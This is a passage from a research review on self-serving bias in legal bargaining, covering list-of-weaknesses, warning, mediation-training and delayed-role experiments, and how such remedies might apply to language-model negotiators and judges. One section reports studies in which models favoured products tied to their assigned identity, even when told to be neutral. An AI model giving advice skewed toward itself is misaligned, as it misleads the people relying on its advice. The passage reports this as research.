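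### How far to trust it

The experiment is small. Settlement rates differed by 31 percentage points, but given the reported standard errors, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere between about 10 and 50. If two more of the pairs who made lists had failed to settle, the result would not have been statistically significant at the usual threshold. Babcock and colleagues write that the students' judgments showed no self-serving bias after the exercise, but the remaining gap was $4,676, and the data would also fit a true gap of $15,000.

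The students might also have guessed what the experimenters wanted. Babcock and colleagues worry about this mainly in the group without the list, where students might exaggerate a litigant's optimism because they think litigants behave that way. They answer that bargaining results counted toward course grades, so playing a part could lower a student's grade. That reply is weaker for the group with the list, because those students had read which way their forecasts were likely to be wrong and earned a reward for guessing the award accurately. A plaintiff could lower her forecast by taking the hint, without reconsidering any evidence.

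Students were told more than the 1997 article reports. Stark and Milyavsky obtained the original materials and print a longer version of the text, which has a paragraph about earlier experiments with the same case before the request to list weaknesses. Students learned that plaintiffs' answers to both questions were typically $20,000 higher than defendants', and that pairs who were far apart were more likely to end up in court because each side was holding out for what it sincerely thought fair.

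The treatment therefore combined a warning about the bias, a description of its consequences, advice on which way to correct, and the list. Babcock and Loewenstein had found that a warning alone changed neither judgments nor settlement, so the list probably contributed something. But it may work only alongside the warning, and testing that would require a group that made the list and received no other information. The paragraph on earlier experiments could also have encouraged settlement directly, because a student who reads that stubbornness about fairness sends people to court has a reason to concede, whatever she thinks of her case.

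### Better predictions, unchanged convictions

Stark and Milyavsky measured the two judgments separately in their own experiment. Half of their 468 law students received the prompt, without one sentence that the researchers thought too suggestive, and listed the weaknesses of their client's case. The researchers raised every sum in the file by half to allow for inflation, so the plaintiff claimed $150,000. The students worked online at home, and the ten most accurate predictions earned gift cards of $50 or $100.

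| Plaintiff's lawyers minus defendant's lawyers | No prompt | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted award | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
| Fair settlement | $16,351 | $15,684 |

The gap in predictions disappeared with the prompt. The figure is negative because plaintiff's lawyers expected slightly less than defendant's lawyers, but the difference is too small to distinguish from zero. The prompt barely changed the gap between the settlements each side considered fair.

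Without the prompt, the gap in predictions was about $5,400 in the original file's dollars, a quarter of what Babcock and colleagues found among MBA students in 1997, so there was less to remove. The fall from $8,172 to −$3,065 is about 1.8 standard errors, which on its own falls short of the usual threshold for significance. The evidence is firmer that the prompt affected predictions differently from fair values (p = .021).

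The students put effort into the task. Stark and Milyavsky read the lists and judged most of them sensible, and the great majority named more than one weakness. A student on the defendant's side wrote that the defendant remembered little, which undercut his claim to have been sober. A student on the plaintiff's side noted that the client had waited months before seeing a doctor. After writing these lists, the students still held a partisan view of what was fair.

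Listing the weaknesses of a case might lower a lawyer's prediction of the award without changing her view of what is fair. A gap in the evidence is a reason to expect less from a judge, but it does not necessarily affect what someone deserves. A lawyer can accept that her client may fail to prove his injuries and still think that a man hit from behind by a driver who had been drinking should receive $55,000. Stark and Milyavsky make the related point that in earlier research, consider-the-opposite prompts mainly improved predictions and assessments of evidence.

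This matters a great deal if convictions about fairness block deals. Suppose that after the exercise both lawyers expect an award of $45,000, and that settling would save each side $15,000. Both sides would then do better with any settlement between $30,000 and $60,000 than at trial. But suppose the plaintiff's lawyer thinks $55,000 is fair and the defendant's lawyer thinks $39,000 is, which is close to the averages in the group without the prompt. If each refuses anything worse than their fair figure, they go to trial even though they agree on the likely award. Stark and Milyavsky point out that in the 1993 experiment, disagreement about fairness predicted impasse even better than disagreement about the award did.

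The 22 of 23 pairs in the 1997 list group that settled may have done so because their views of fairness converged. Babcock and colleagues asked participants what settlement would be fair, but they published only the predictions, and they worded the fairness question so that it partly called for another prediction. Another possibility is that people give up a fairness conviction more readily than they admit once they no longer expect a judge to agree with it. A study could test these explanations by combining Stark and Milyavsky's clearer question with bargaining for stakes. Stark and Milyavsky's students did negotiate in class afterwards in most cases, but the study did not cover those negotiations.

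Stark and Milyavsky also tested whether some people respond better to the prompt than others. They used a 42-item questionnaire to measure each student's need for closure, meaning a preference for a definite answer over uncertainty. Students who scored higher were more partisan. The prompt helped them about as much as it helped the others, although the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate difference.

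### Lawyers with real cases

The largest test on practising lawyers found no benefit from listing weaknesses. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, recruited litigators from 44 American states who had a case due for trial within six to twelve months. Each lawyer named the minimum result that would count as a win, then estimated the probability of doing at least that well. Some lawyers, chosen at random, wrote down reasons they might fall short before giving their estimate. The researchers telephoned after the cases ended and compared results with goals for 481 lawyers.

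On average, the lawyers gave themselves a 64.3 percent chance of success, and 56.8 percent succeeded. The average estimate was the same for the 212 who had listed reasons first and the 269 who had not. With samples this large, a reduction of more than about four points would probably have been detectable, and removing the overconfidence would have taken a reduction of seven or eight. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also checked calibration, such as whether lawyers who say 70 percent win about 70 percent of the time. Among lawyers who put their chances above 60 percent, both groups were similarly overconfident.

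Unlike the 1997 experiment, this one did not compare opposing lawyers' estimates of the same case, so its result concerns overconfidence and not the gap between two sides. The researchers also did not test whether listing reasons led to more settlements, or measure lawyers' judgments of fair value.

The exercise was also milder. The lawyers were not told about the bias or that their estimates were likely to be too high. Eighteen of those asked for reasons gave none, and 41.6 percent of those who answered gave only one. The first reason concerned the facts of the case, including its weaknesses and problems of evidence, 37.5 percent of the time. It concerned the judge or jury about a quarter of the time, and the skill or preparation of the lawyers involved only 3.2 percent of the time. A lawyer who writes that juries are unpredictable has given a reason she might lose without identifying a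 weakness in her own case.

Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that the goal may have acted as an anchor, a starting figure from which people adjust too little. The lawyers had named a desirable result before they listed any reasons against it, whereas students in the accident experiments wrote their lists before committing to any number. The researchers also think that lawyers' deeper investment in real cases may have made them more resistant. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations. They cite another failure, in which Newby-Clark and colleagues asked people to imagine pessimistic scenarios before predicting when they would finish a task, and the predictions were just as optimistic.

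### Reminders and second estimates

Several researchers have tried to correct partisan predictions after people have argued for a side. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, used a classroom exercise with 391 law students at two leading American schools. In groups of three, the students acted out a Supreme Court argument in a real insider-trading case, one for the government, one for the defendant and one as a justice. In all but one semester, they learned their roles less than an hour before the argument. Afterwards each predicted who would win.

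Half of the students on the government's side predicted that the government would win, compared with 40 percent of those acting as justices and a fifth of those on the defendant's side. In two semesters, a random half of the class saw a message before predicting that reminded the advocates they had been playing a part and asked for their opinion as a neutral, sober observer. The gap between the two sides' predictions was 26 percentage points among students who saw the message and 31 among comparable students who did not.

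Only 51 advocates saw the message, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The message did seem to make students on both sides more likely to predict a government win, and Spamann suggests that it pushed a class that leaned toward the defendant closer to even odds. Because both sides moved in the same direction, the gap between them hardly changed. A reminder to be neutral does not identify any particular argument that the student has neglected. Spamann mentions an experiment by Schweizer that used a much more specific procedure. Participants estimated each input to a probability calculation separately, then saw what their estimates implied, and the bias went away.

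Jeklic (2023), in *Can you trust your lawyer's call?*, tested 166 people acting as legal advisers. Those advising the claimant expected awards 69 percent higher than those advising the defendant, and each side found its own arguments about 30 percent more convincing than its opponent's. Jeklic tried alerting advisers to the bias, asking them to consider the other party's perspective, and dialectical bootstrapping, in which a person assumes that their first estimate is wrong, works out why, makes a second estimate and averages the two. The interventions reduced the bias but did not remove it.

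Averaging also limits how much a second estimate can correct the first. If an adviser first expects $60,000 and then, after hard thought, $30,000, the average is $45,000, so half of the original error remains even if the second estimate is exactly right. Mondaq's *Do Lawyers Experience Unconscious Bias in Evaluating Client Positions*, a mediator's account of the study, adds that the advisers anchored on their first estimates and were unwilling to move far from them.

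Timing may explain some of the differences between these experiments. The exercise worked best on predictions when people wrote down specific weaknesses before giving any figure. It did less when they had already named a goal, as the litigators had, or an estimate, as Jeklic's advisers had. The comparison is loose because the participants, cases and instructions also differed. But the order is easy to change, so anyone using the exercise has reason to put the list first.

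### Arguing the opponent's case

A weakness in the plaintiff's case is usually an argument for the defendant, so writing the opponent's case might seem to be the same exercise. In the accident experiments it was not. Garth Sundem, who interviewed Loewenstein about this research for a book, wrote in Scientific American that having people write an essay on the other side's point of view did not work, while having both sides list the holes in their own case "helped a bit". (That is a modest way to describe a fall in impasse from 35 to 4 percent.)

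The most likely explanation is that a person can write a good essay for the other side without believing it, as lawyers and debaters routinely do, whereas listing the weaknesses of one's own case means admitting a problem with something one relies on. People may also imagine a worse opponent than the one they have. *A Decision-Making Perspective to Negotiation* (Tsay and Bazerman, 2009) describes research by Ross and Ward in which people on opposite sides of the abortion debate exaggerated how far apart the two camps were. A plaintiff who imagines a callous defendant may become more sure of her own position.

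Tsay and Bazerman report that negotiators who fail to consider their opponent's perspective overlook valuable information, such as why the opponent is willing to sell at that price. Considering that perspective may also improve judgments of fairness. Stark and Milyavsky found that listing weaknesses did not change judgments of fair value, and they recommend trying perspective-taking instead. For instance, a plaintiff's lawyer might look for an innocent explanation of the defendant's conduct. Stark and Milyavsky cite experiments in which considering other people's views reduced self-centred judgments about fair pay, one's own share of a group's work, and how to divide a limited resource.

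*When Perspective Taking Increases Taking* (Epley, Caruso and Bazerman, 2006) seriously complicates the last of these experiments. People who considered the other group members' perspectives said that a smaller share would be fair for themselves, but then took more than people who had not. The researchers' explanation is that in a competitive setting, thinking about the others leads people to expect selfishness from them, so they take more to protect themselves. The effect was weaker when the setting was cooperative.

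Perspective-taking made bargainers' fairness judgments less self-serving but their conduct worse, which is nearly the reverse of what the list experiments found. In 1997, students who listed the weaknesses in their own case settled far more often, but in 2019 the same kind of list did not change their estimates of fair value. Judging a remedy by its effect on stated fairness could therefore make perspective-taking look too good and listing weaknesses look too weak. A bargainer who takes the opponent's perspective and concludes that the opponent is about to make an extreme demand has a reason to make one first. Listing weaknesses does not prompt that thought, because it directs attention to the evidence and the judge.

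### Asking a model to criticise its own case

No published experiment appears to have had two bargaining language models list the weaknesses of their own cases, but there is research on related tasks. In *Could You Be Wrong*, Hills (2025) had language models answer questions, then asked them a follow-up question that psychologists use to improve human decisions. The models pointed out errors, contrary evidence and alternative readings that their first answers had left out, even though they had this information all along. This resembles people's neglect of unfavorable evidence, and it is a good reason to try the exercise on negotiating agents. But the models in this study had no client whose interest favored one answer.

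Self-criticism can also make a model's judgment worse. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to find problems in their own answers to reasoning questions and then improve them. Without outside information about which answers were wrong, accuracy fell because the models also abandoned correct answers. Current models reason far better than those in the experiment, but a request to find problems still implies that there are some. A model representing a plaintiff with a strong case may therefore lower an accurate forecast simply to comply.

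Andric's simulation of regulatory bargaining comes closest to testing this remedy during negotiation. Agreement rose when agents kept a private notebook that included an assessment of their opponents. The notebook had other headings too, so the results can't show whether thinking about opponents helped. But ready-made notes did not help, so an agent should probably write its own list of weaknesses instead of receiving one from its principal.

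A proper test would have to record the agent's prediction, its judgment of a fair value and its demand separately, since there is reason to expect that listing weaknesses would affect each differently.

The forecast is the measure most likely to change, because language models follow instructions readily and the 1997 text included the direction of the correction. A smaller gap between two agents' forecasts would therefore be poor evidence that either had reconsidered the file. The researcher needs one comparison group whose agents receive the same hint but make no list, and another whose agents make the list without the hint. Varying the strength of the case would also help. An agent that is weighing the evidence should lower its forecast a lot when its case has serious flaws and very little otherwise, while one that is only complying will lower it by about the same amount each time.

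It is harder to predict how listing weaknesses will affect a model's estimate of the fair value. People's estimates did not change, perhaps because evidence about their chances of winning did not alter their convictions about what was fair. A model may have no comparable conviction, and its answer may depend on whatever is in its prompt, just as GPT-4o's answers to Hosseini and Khanna's division problems changed with the form of the question. If the model's estimate falls after it lists the weaknesses, the researcher should ask for it again in different words before concluding that the model has changed its view.

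The opening demand may not change, but that need not be a failure, because an agent can privately conclude that its case is weak and still open high, as a competent human lawyer would. Impasse depends on whether the agent becomes readier to accept a reasonable offer later. Okada and colleagues found only a weak link between what their agents said about credit and blame and how they treated their partners, so an agent could easily correct its forecast without bargaining differently. The test should therefore record the lowest offer each agent accepts, as well as its opening demand and the result.

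Students wrote their lists on paper that only the experimenters saw. A language model's list normally stays in the text it uses to compose its next message, so the model may repeat a weakness to the opponent. To prevent this, a developer could have one copy of the model write the list and the forecast, and pass only the forecast to the copy that negotiates. This would also help a researcher find out how the list affects settlement. If an agent settles more often when it receives only the corrected forecast, the forecast is responsible. If it does so only when it can still see the list, the list is affecting its bargaining in some other way.

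The exercise can also hurt a party that does it alone. In the 1997 experiment both students in a pair made lists, but someone who deploys a single negotiating agent can't count on the other side doing the same. A plaintiff whose true expected award is $30,000, and who would save $10,000 in fees by settling, should refuse anything under $20,000. If the exercise corrects her agent's forecast from $45,000 to $30,000, the agent stops turning down good offers. If the agent overshoots and forecasts $15,000, it will accept anything over $5,000. A tally of deals would then count a $12,000 settlement as a success, even though it left her $8,000 worse off, on average, than going to trial.

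## Warnings and training about the bias

The text that accompanied the 1997 list of weaknesses also warned students about the bias. A warning alone would take much less effort, because nobody would have to list weaknesses.

Warnings are easy to confuse with fairness instructions and training. A warning tells people that the bias exists, and sometimes which way it skews judgment. A fairness instruction asks for neutral judgment without mentioning any particular error. Training gives people practice, over weeks or years, in looking at disputes as an outsider would. A warning can fail because listeners think it is about other people, and a fairness instruction can fail because they think they are already being fair. Training may work in the classroom but not carry over to a case where the trainee has a client.

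### Telling disputants about the bias

Babcock and Loewenstein tested the warning without the list. Disputants who learned about the bias were as biased as those who did not, and they settled no more often. Babcock and colleagues report that the warned disputants expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think themselves immune. They give no figures for this result, so the warning could still have had a modest effect. But the result agrees with older research, including a 1977 study in which Fischhoff told people about hindsight bias and its effects, or advised them to work harder, and neither reduced the bias.

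Instructions to be fair have done no better. Stark and Milyavsky cite a 1984 study by Lord, Lepper and Preston in which an instruction to weigh evidence fairly and impartially did not reduce people's bias, but an instruction to consider the opposite did. Someone who already believes she is impartial has no reason to change when asked to be impartial, but she can still look for contrary arguments if asked. Stark and Milyavsky also quote the psychologist Hal Arkes, who in 1981 called it "absolutely worthless" to describe a bias to people and then tell them not to be influenced by it.

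### The bias blind spot

People tend to see bias in others more readily than in themselves. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) named this tendency in *The Bias Blind Spot* and tested it in several ways.

Researchers first asked 24 Stanford students to rate, from 1 to 9, how strongly they and the average American showed eight biases, including taking credit for successes while blaming failures on circumstances, and thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it. The students rated themselves at 5.31 and the average American at 6.75. A second class rated themselves at 5.05 and their classmates at 5.85, a smaller gap. Part of the first gap therefore probably came from the students' beliefs about Stanford students in general rather than about themselves.

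In another experiment, Pronin and colleagues tested whether people would admit a bias they had just shown. They had 91 students rate themselves against other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that 70 to 80 percent of people overrate themselves in this way, and said how an objective measure would rate them. Of the 79, only 24 percent said it would rate them less favorably than they had rated themselves, while 63 percent said their ratings were accurate and 13 percent said they had been too modest.

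About 60 of the 91 students stood by an above-average rating. Some of them were right, but if "average" means the midpoint of the group, only about 45 could have been above it.

The last experiment is the most like a lawsuit, because two people had opposite interests in the same question. Twenty pairs of students took a test of "social intelligence". The experimenters gave one student in each pair a made-up score at the 80th percentile and the other a made-up score at the 30th. In 15 pairs the high scorer thought the test more valid than the low scorer did. All the students then read about people's tendency to believe in tests that flatter them. Students in those 15 pairs still said that the score had influenced their partner's opinion of the test (4.30 on a seven-point scale) more than their own (3.57). The difference came mainly from the high scorers. Low scorers saw almost as much influence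 in themselves as in their partners.

Pronin (2007) identifies two causes of the blind spot besides the wish to think well of oneself. People look inward to judge whether they are biased, but bias mostly operates outside awareness, so they find nothing. They also assume that they see things as they are, so they conclude that anyone who disagrees has a distorted view. *Objectivity in the eye of the beholder*, an earlier review, also traces the blind spot to self-enhancement and to this assumption, which psychologists call naive realism.

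This explains how people can understand and believe a warning without benefiting from it. Suppose a plaintiff reads that litigants overestimate their cases. She checks her own reasoning, notices no distortion, and concludes that the warning applies to the defendant. She expects an award of $39,000 and learns that the defendant expects $24,000, close to the averages in the 1993 experiment. If she thought they were equally prone to bias, she might move toward the midpoint of $31,500. But if she thinks only he is biased, she has no reason to change her forecast in response to his. The warning may even make her less willing to compromise, because it gives her a respectable reason to dismiss his view.

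### Training and experience

Babcock and colleagues doubt that experience would reduce the bias where warnings fail. Negotiators would have to discover their own bias, and the discovery would have to reduce it. To discover it, a litigant would have to go to trial repeatedly and do worse than expected each time, and even then she could blame unfair judges. The researchers also point out that experienced trial lawyers and school contract negotiators seem to show the bias.

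Mediation training is a more promising kind of experience, because a mediator helps both sides talk and represents neither. Frenkel and Stark (2015), law professors who run mediation clinics, ask in *Improving Lawyers’ Judgment* whether it reduces lawyers' bias. Their article reviews other people's research and does not test the training, and they call their arguments preliminary and speculative.

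Frenkel and Stark base their case on two things a mediator has to do: imagine alternative outcomes and see the dispute from each party's side. Both habits resemble exercises that have reduced bias in laboratories, and Frenkel and Stark cite research showing that doing such exercises works better than hearing about biases. They acknowledge that it is unresolved whether a lawyer keeps these habits when she goes back to representing one client. A mediator has one advantage over a litigator because she regularly hears two confident accounts of the same case. But given the blind spot, she may learn mostly about other people's bias.

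The best evidence they offer comes from a 2008 study by Kiser, Asher and McShane of more than 2,000 California cases that went to trial. The study counted a "decision error" whenever a party turned down a settlement offer and then did no better at trial. Plaintiffs made such errors in 61.2 percent of cases and defendants in 24.3 percent, though defendants' errors cost far more on average ($1,140,000 against $43,100). Neither a lawyer's years of experience nor the ranking of her law school made an appreciable difference. Having a lawyer who also worked as a mediator did:

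| Personal injury cases | All lawyers | Lawyers who were also mediators |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs' error rate | 53.2% | 45.2% |
| Defendants' error rate | 26.3% | 16.8% |

This is only a correlation. The lawyer-mediators had at least 30 hours of training, and most were practicing mediators, but nobody assigned them to the training. Lawyers who are already even-handed may be more likely to take up mediation. Frenkel and Stark note that clients also make the final decision on an offer and sometimes refuse for reasons other than money.

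The error rate is also an imperfect measure of bias. Leaving legal costs aside, a plaintiff with a 40 percent chance of winning $100,000 has an expected award of $40,000, so she can reasonably refuse a $20,000 offer. But 60 percent of such plaintiffs will win nothing, and their refusals will count as errors. Lawyer-mediators might have lower error rates because they forecast better, or because they steer clients away from such gambles.

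### Warning a model that acts as a judge

Warnings are easier to test on language models than on people, because a researcher can give the same model the same case with and without the biasing information. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this comparison to measure bias in individual decisions, which is impossible with people.

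Most research on warning models about bias concerns models that act as judges, choosing the better of two answers to a question. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on seven biases. For authority bias, they added invented citations to the wrong answers only. In one condition, the prompt named and described the bias before the model chose. The table shows how many percentage points this warning added to the model's score. The score is accuracy for every bias except position bias, where it is how often the model made the same choice when the answers swapped places.

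| Bias toward answers that | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cite authorities | +11.8 | +11.6 | +23.8 |
| the majority supports | +1.4 | +0.6 | +5.6 |
| sound confident | 0.0 | +3.6 | +3.6 |
| have a positive tone | +4.4 | −0.2 | +2.3 |
| come first | −1.8 | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| are longer | +1.2 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| have polished formatting | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

The warning helped in 13 of the 21 combinations, made no difference in one and slightly worsened results in seven. The average gain was 3.4 points, or 1.3 points with authority bias excluded.

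Yin and colleagues suggest that the models have already learned about these biases but apply that knowledge only when a prompt mentions them. The experiment is also consistent with a simpler explanation. In the authority test, the invented citations always accompanied the wrong answer, so a model could improve just by giving citations less weight, without judging any answer better. A test in which some correct answers also cited real authorities would help distinguish these explanations.

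Yin and colleagues also had each model criticize its first judgment for bias and then decide again. This helped in 20 of 21 combinations, but less than the advance warning against authority bias did. Of the 106 cases that Claude Opus 4.6 initially got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and self-criticism corrected 28. Typically the model recognized that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still labeled its earlier judgment unbiased. This seems similar to how the students read about a bias and then denied having shown it.

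In another check, though, Yin and colleagues found no equivalent of the blind spot. They told Claude that the judgment it was reviewing was either its own or a different model's. Final accuracy differed by at most 0.8 percentage points, so Claude did not go noticeably easier on its own work. Pronin and colleagues' students, by contrast, rated themselves less biased than their partners when asked about the same bias.

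Elsewhere warnings have had less consistent effects. In *BiasFreeBench*, Xu, He and colleagues (2025) ended each question with a warning that named the relevant type of social bias. One question was whether a jogger or a wheelchair user was the productive one in an office, with no evidence either way. With the warning, the share of stereotype-free answers to such questions hardly changed for Llama 3.1 (52.4 to 52.6 percent) but rose from 46.9 to 56.5 percent for GPT-4o mini. In longer conversations, the same warning raised Llama 3.1's score from 76.8 to 89.2 percent and GPT-4o mini's from 66.3 to 93.6 percent.

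Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, put misleading sentences into prompts and compared a warning with a procedure that found and rewrote those sentences. These are GPT-4o's accuracy rates on 100 medical questions:

| Misleading content | No remedy | Warning | Sentences rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| "70% of answers are B" | 62% | 69% | 90% |
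| "Most people think it's B" | 63% | 90% | 91% |
| Severe punishment for wrongly choosing A | 4% | 14% | 90% |
| Several of these together | 0% | 0% | 88% |

In the table, A is the correct option and B is the wrong one, and the first column paraphrases the inserted text. The warning worked almost as well as rewriting when the text appealed to majority opinion, but it didn't help when several pressures were combined. A warning leaves the misleading material in the model's input. A negotiating agent also has to keep the information that might bias it, at least by the time it bargains, because it can't represent a plaintiff without knowing which side it is on.

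### Telling a model to be neutral

General instructions to be fair have worked less well on models than warnings that name a bias. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on judgment problems with and without a request to rely on objective facts and evaluate all options fairly. The request raised accuracy from 44.7 to 51.7 percent for in-group bias, the tendency to favor members of one's own group, but lowered it from 42.8 to 21.8 percent for hyperbolic discounting, an excessive preference for immediate rewards. Averaged over all the judgment biases, the request lowered accuracy by 4.4 points.

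Huang and colleagues suggest that the request may disrupt rules of thumb that were working well. But accuracy here means giving the same answer as when the problem had no biasing detail, so an instruction that changed a model's reasoning for some harmless reason could also lower the score. Even so, a fairness instruction clearly does not improve every judgment.

*CogBias* did not test whether an instruction can stop a model from favoring its own side. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, come closer to testing this. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for advice on decisions that involved one of the models by name. In one case, a hospital wanted to know how safe a medical chatbot was. The researchers varied only which company's model powered the chatbot and which model the prompt said the adviser was.

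When the prompt identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, the model rated a GPT-powered chatbot safer than a Gemini-powered one (4.77 against 4.61 on a seven-point scale). When the prompt identified it as Gemini, it preferred the Gemini-powered one (5.12 against 4.57). The preference followed the assigned identity, much as a litigant's view of a case follows the assigned side. Across all the decisions, the ratings favored the option linked to the assigned identity 65.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected of an even-handed adviser.

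Lehr and colleagues then repeated six of the twelve tests with an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased". The preference was unchanged in five and slightly weaker in the sixth, and the overall rate fell only to 64.9 percent. They argue that the models were not just playing a part, since a model playing an unbiased adviser should have dropped the preference. But the models may not have recognized which detail to ignore. Warning them that advisers tend to favor products built on their own model might have worked better, but Lehr and colleagues did not try this.

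*Beyond the Surface* (2025) studies a related bias, the tendency of model judges to favor their own writing. It notes that little research had tried to reduce this bias, and it looks for a remedy in the responses' style and the training data.

### Are models easier to warn because they have no pride?

The blind spot suggests an argument that warnings should work on models even though they fail on people:

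1. Warnings fail on people because each person thinks the warning applies to others.
2. People think so because they want to see themselves as fair-minded.
3. Language models have no such self-regard.
4. So a model will accept that a warning applies to it.
5. A model that accepts a warning will correct its judgment.

It would follow that a warned model negotiator should judge its case fairly.

The warned disputants and Pronin and colleagues' students provide good evidence that people think the bias doesn't apply to them. Warnings may also fail because a plaintiff who admits that she is probably too optimistic still doesn't know whether to lower her forecast by $2,000 or $20,000.

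The claim that people exempt themselves from the bias out of self-regard is weaker. If self-regard were the cause, people should deny every unflattering weakness, but Pronin and colleagues' students did not claim to procrastinate less than their classmates or to be better at predicting when they would finish a task. People can see these failings in themselves, at least afterwards. Pronin and colleagues conclude that the blind spot arises partly because most biases are hard to notice in oneself.

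The evidence still leaves a large role for self-regard, because the biases that people find hard to notice are mostly also embarrassing. In a survey of 76 airport travelers, people's claims to be less biased than others correlated more strongly with how badly a bias reflects on a person (0.70) than with how hard it is to notice (0.42, which could be due to chance).

If the problem arises partly because bias is hard to notice, models may have it too, even without pride. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) compared the social bias in models' word associations with the bias they expressed when asked to reflect on those associations. Alignment training, which developers use to make a model behave as they intend, greatly reduced the bias models expressed on reflection but left the bias in their associations about the same. A model can therefore appear unbiased when it reflects on its associations while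 its other answers remain biased.

The argument also requires models to judge themselves as they would judge others, which is doubtful because the evidence conflicts. Claude reviewed its own judgments as strictly as another model's, but GPT-4o and Gemini preferred products associated with their assigned names. The models Lehr and colleagues tested favored whatever identity they were assigned, including a fictional model called Kingo. Lehr and colleagues do not think this shows feelings or a human sense of self, but the argument does not depend on either.

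The least reliable step is going from accepting a warning to correcting the judgment. Models usually try to comply with a prompt, but GPT-4o still answered no medical question correctly when warned about several misleading sentences at once. In Yin and colleagues' tests, Claude sometimes identified the fake citation that had misled it but kept its choice anyway.

When a warning works on a model, the reason probably has more to do with how specific the instruction was than with the model's lack of pride. Naming a visible cue, such as a citation or a majority opinion, often helped a great deal, while asking for neutrality did little. A warning to a negotiating agent should therefore name the error and its direction ("advisers to plaintiffs tend to forecast awards that are too high") before the agent makes a forecast.

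### From judging to bargaining

None of these experiments warned a model that was bargaining for one side. A judge's only task is to choose the better answer, so a warning about bias supports that task. A plaintiff's agent is told to get money for its principal, and a warning that it may favor the plaintiff seems to conflict with that instruction. The agent might lower only its private forecast, lower its demands as well, or treat the warning as irrelevant to an advocate.

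The warning could also make the agent expect bias from its opponent, as warned human disputants did, because a model may have learned this suspicion from human writing. A researcher could test this by asking each warned agent how far off its own forecast and its opponent's are likely to be. If the agent gives a much larger figure for its opponent, the warning has reproduced the blind spot.

The agents' forecasts also need a baseline. Suppose a model with no assigned side forecasts an award of $30,000, while the plaintiff's agent forecasts $40,000 and the defendant's agent $22,000. A warning that corrects the bias should bring both agents close to $30,000. If it instead moves the plaintiff's agent to $21,000 and the defendant's to $37,000, the pair will probably settle, and a count of deals would make the warning look successful. But the forecasts would be about as far from the baseline as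 before, with each agent now too pessimistic about its principal's case.

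## Judging the case before learning one's role

Delayed role assignment, in which the parties judge the case before they learn their side, is meant to prevent bias from forming, whereas warnings and lists of weaknesses are meant to correct it afterward.

### The 1995 experiment

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, tested this on public policy and law students with the accident case. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, describes the procedure in detail. Some students learned their role before they read the file, named a fair settlement and predicted the judge's award. Others did these three things first and learned their role just before bargaining. The researchers told everyone that the other party would not see these answers, so nobody had a reason to inflate a figure to influence the bargaining.

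Of the pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28 percent never settled, compared with 6 percent of those who learned them late. The late pairs also settled sooner. Plaintiffs predicted an award about $18,600 higher than defendants did in the early pairs, and about $6,900 higher in the late pairs. The two sides also disagreed more about what settlement would be fair in the early pairs.

The late group made their predictions before learning which side they would take, so their $6,900 gap must be due to chance. Chance may also explain some of the early group's gap.

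The predictions alone don't explain why so many more of the late pairs settled. Under the fee schedule, the average early pair still had a settlement that both sides should have preferred to trial at the fourth exchange of offers, and the average late pair still had one at the fifth. One more chance to settle seems too little to cut impasses from 28 to 6 percent. The early group's failures probably came from pairs with unusually wide gaps between their predictions, or from students who refused terms they thought unfair. The effect may also have been unusually large in 1995, since Hippel and Hoeppner found a much smaller one when they repeated the experiment.

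### Reading the file without a side

Autor's account of the hypothesis behind the design is that it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it. A student who reads the case as the plaintiff can find a reason to doubt each unfavorable piece of testimony as she comes to it, whereas one who has already concluded that the claim is worth $25,000 would have to revise that estimate.

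The students' views of the arguments fit this account. After bargaining, each student rated from 0 to 10 how much weight a judge would give to 16 arguments, eight for each side. Landeo reports that students who had known their role from the start leaned further toward their own side's arguments. Students who learned their role after reading the case gave more even ratings, even though they had by then argued for their side for up to half an hour, so neutral reading seems to have had a lasting effect. However, because students gave the ratings after the negotiation, those who had just settled amicably may have been more generous to the other side's case.

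Autor also points out that once the analysis accounts for differences in the two sides' perceptions, when people learn their roles no longer seems to matter for settlement. This would be expected if learning the role early causes impasse by distorting how people see the case. But the researchers controlled only when people learned their roles, not how they saw the case, so some other difference between pairs could have affected both their perceptions and their willingness to settle.

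Unlike the early students, the late students had no side when they read the file or when they wrote down their figures, and either difference could have helped. A student who has written $25,000 on a form may stick to it simply because she wrote it, even if she would otherwise have raised her figure after a second look at the file. Separating the two effects would take a third group that learns its role after reading the file but before giving any figure.

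Paese and Yonker (2001) found that some bias remained in fairness judgments even when negotiators had no chance to take in mainly the facts that suited them. Such selective encoding therefore explains only part of the bias.

### Asking for an impartial view afterwards

Unlike the students who learned their roles late, professionals usually argue for a client first and then have to judge impartially what the case is worth. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people can do this.

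In one experiment, 112 participants worked in groups of four as the buyer of a company, the seller, and an agent for each. All four read the same packet about the company. The agents advised their principals in reports that both principals saw. Each agent then wrote a valuation for the experimenter alone. They were told to be as impartial as possible and offered a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of an expert panel's figure. The experts had valued the company at $14 million. On average, sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

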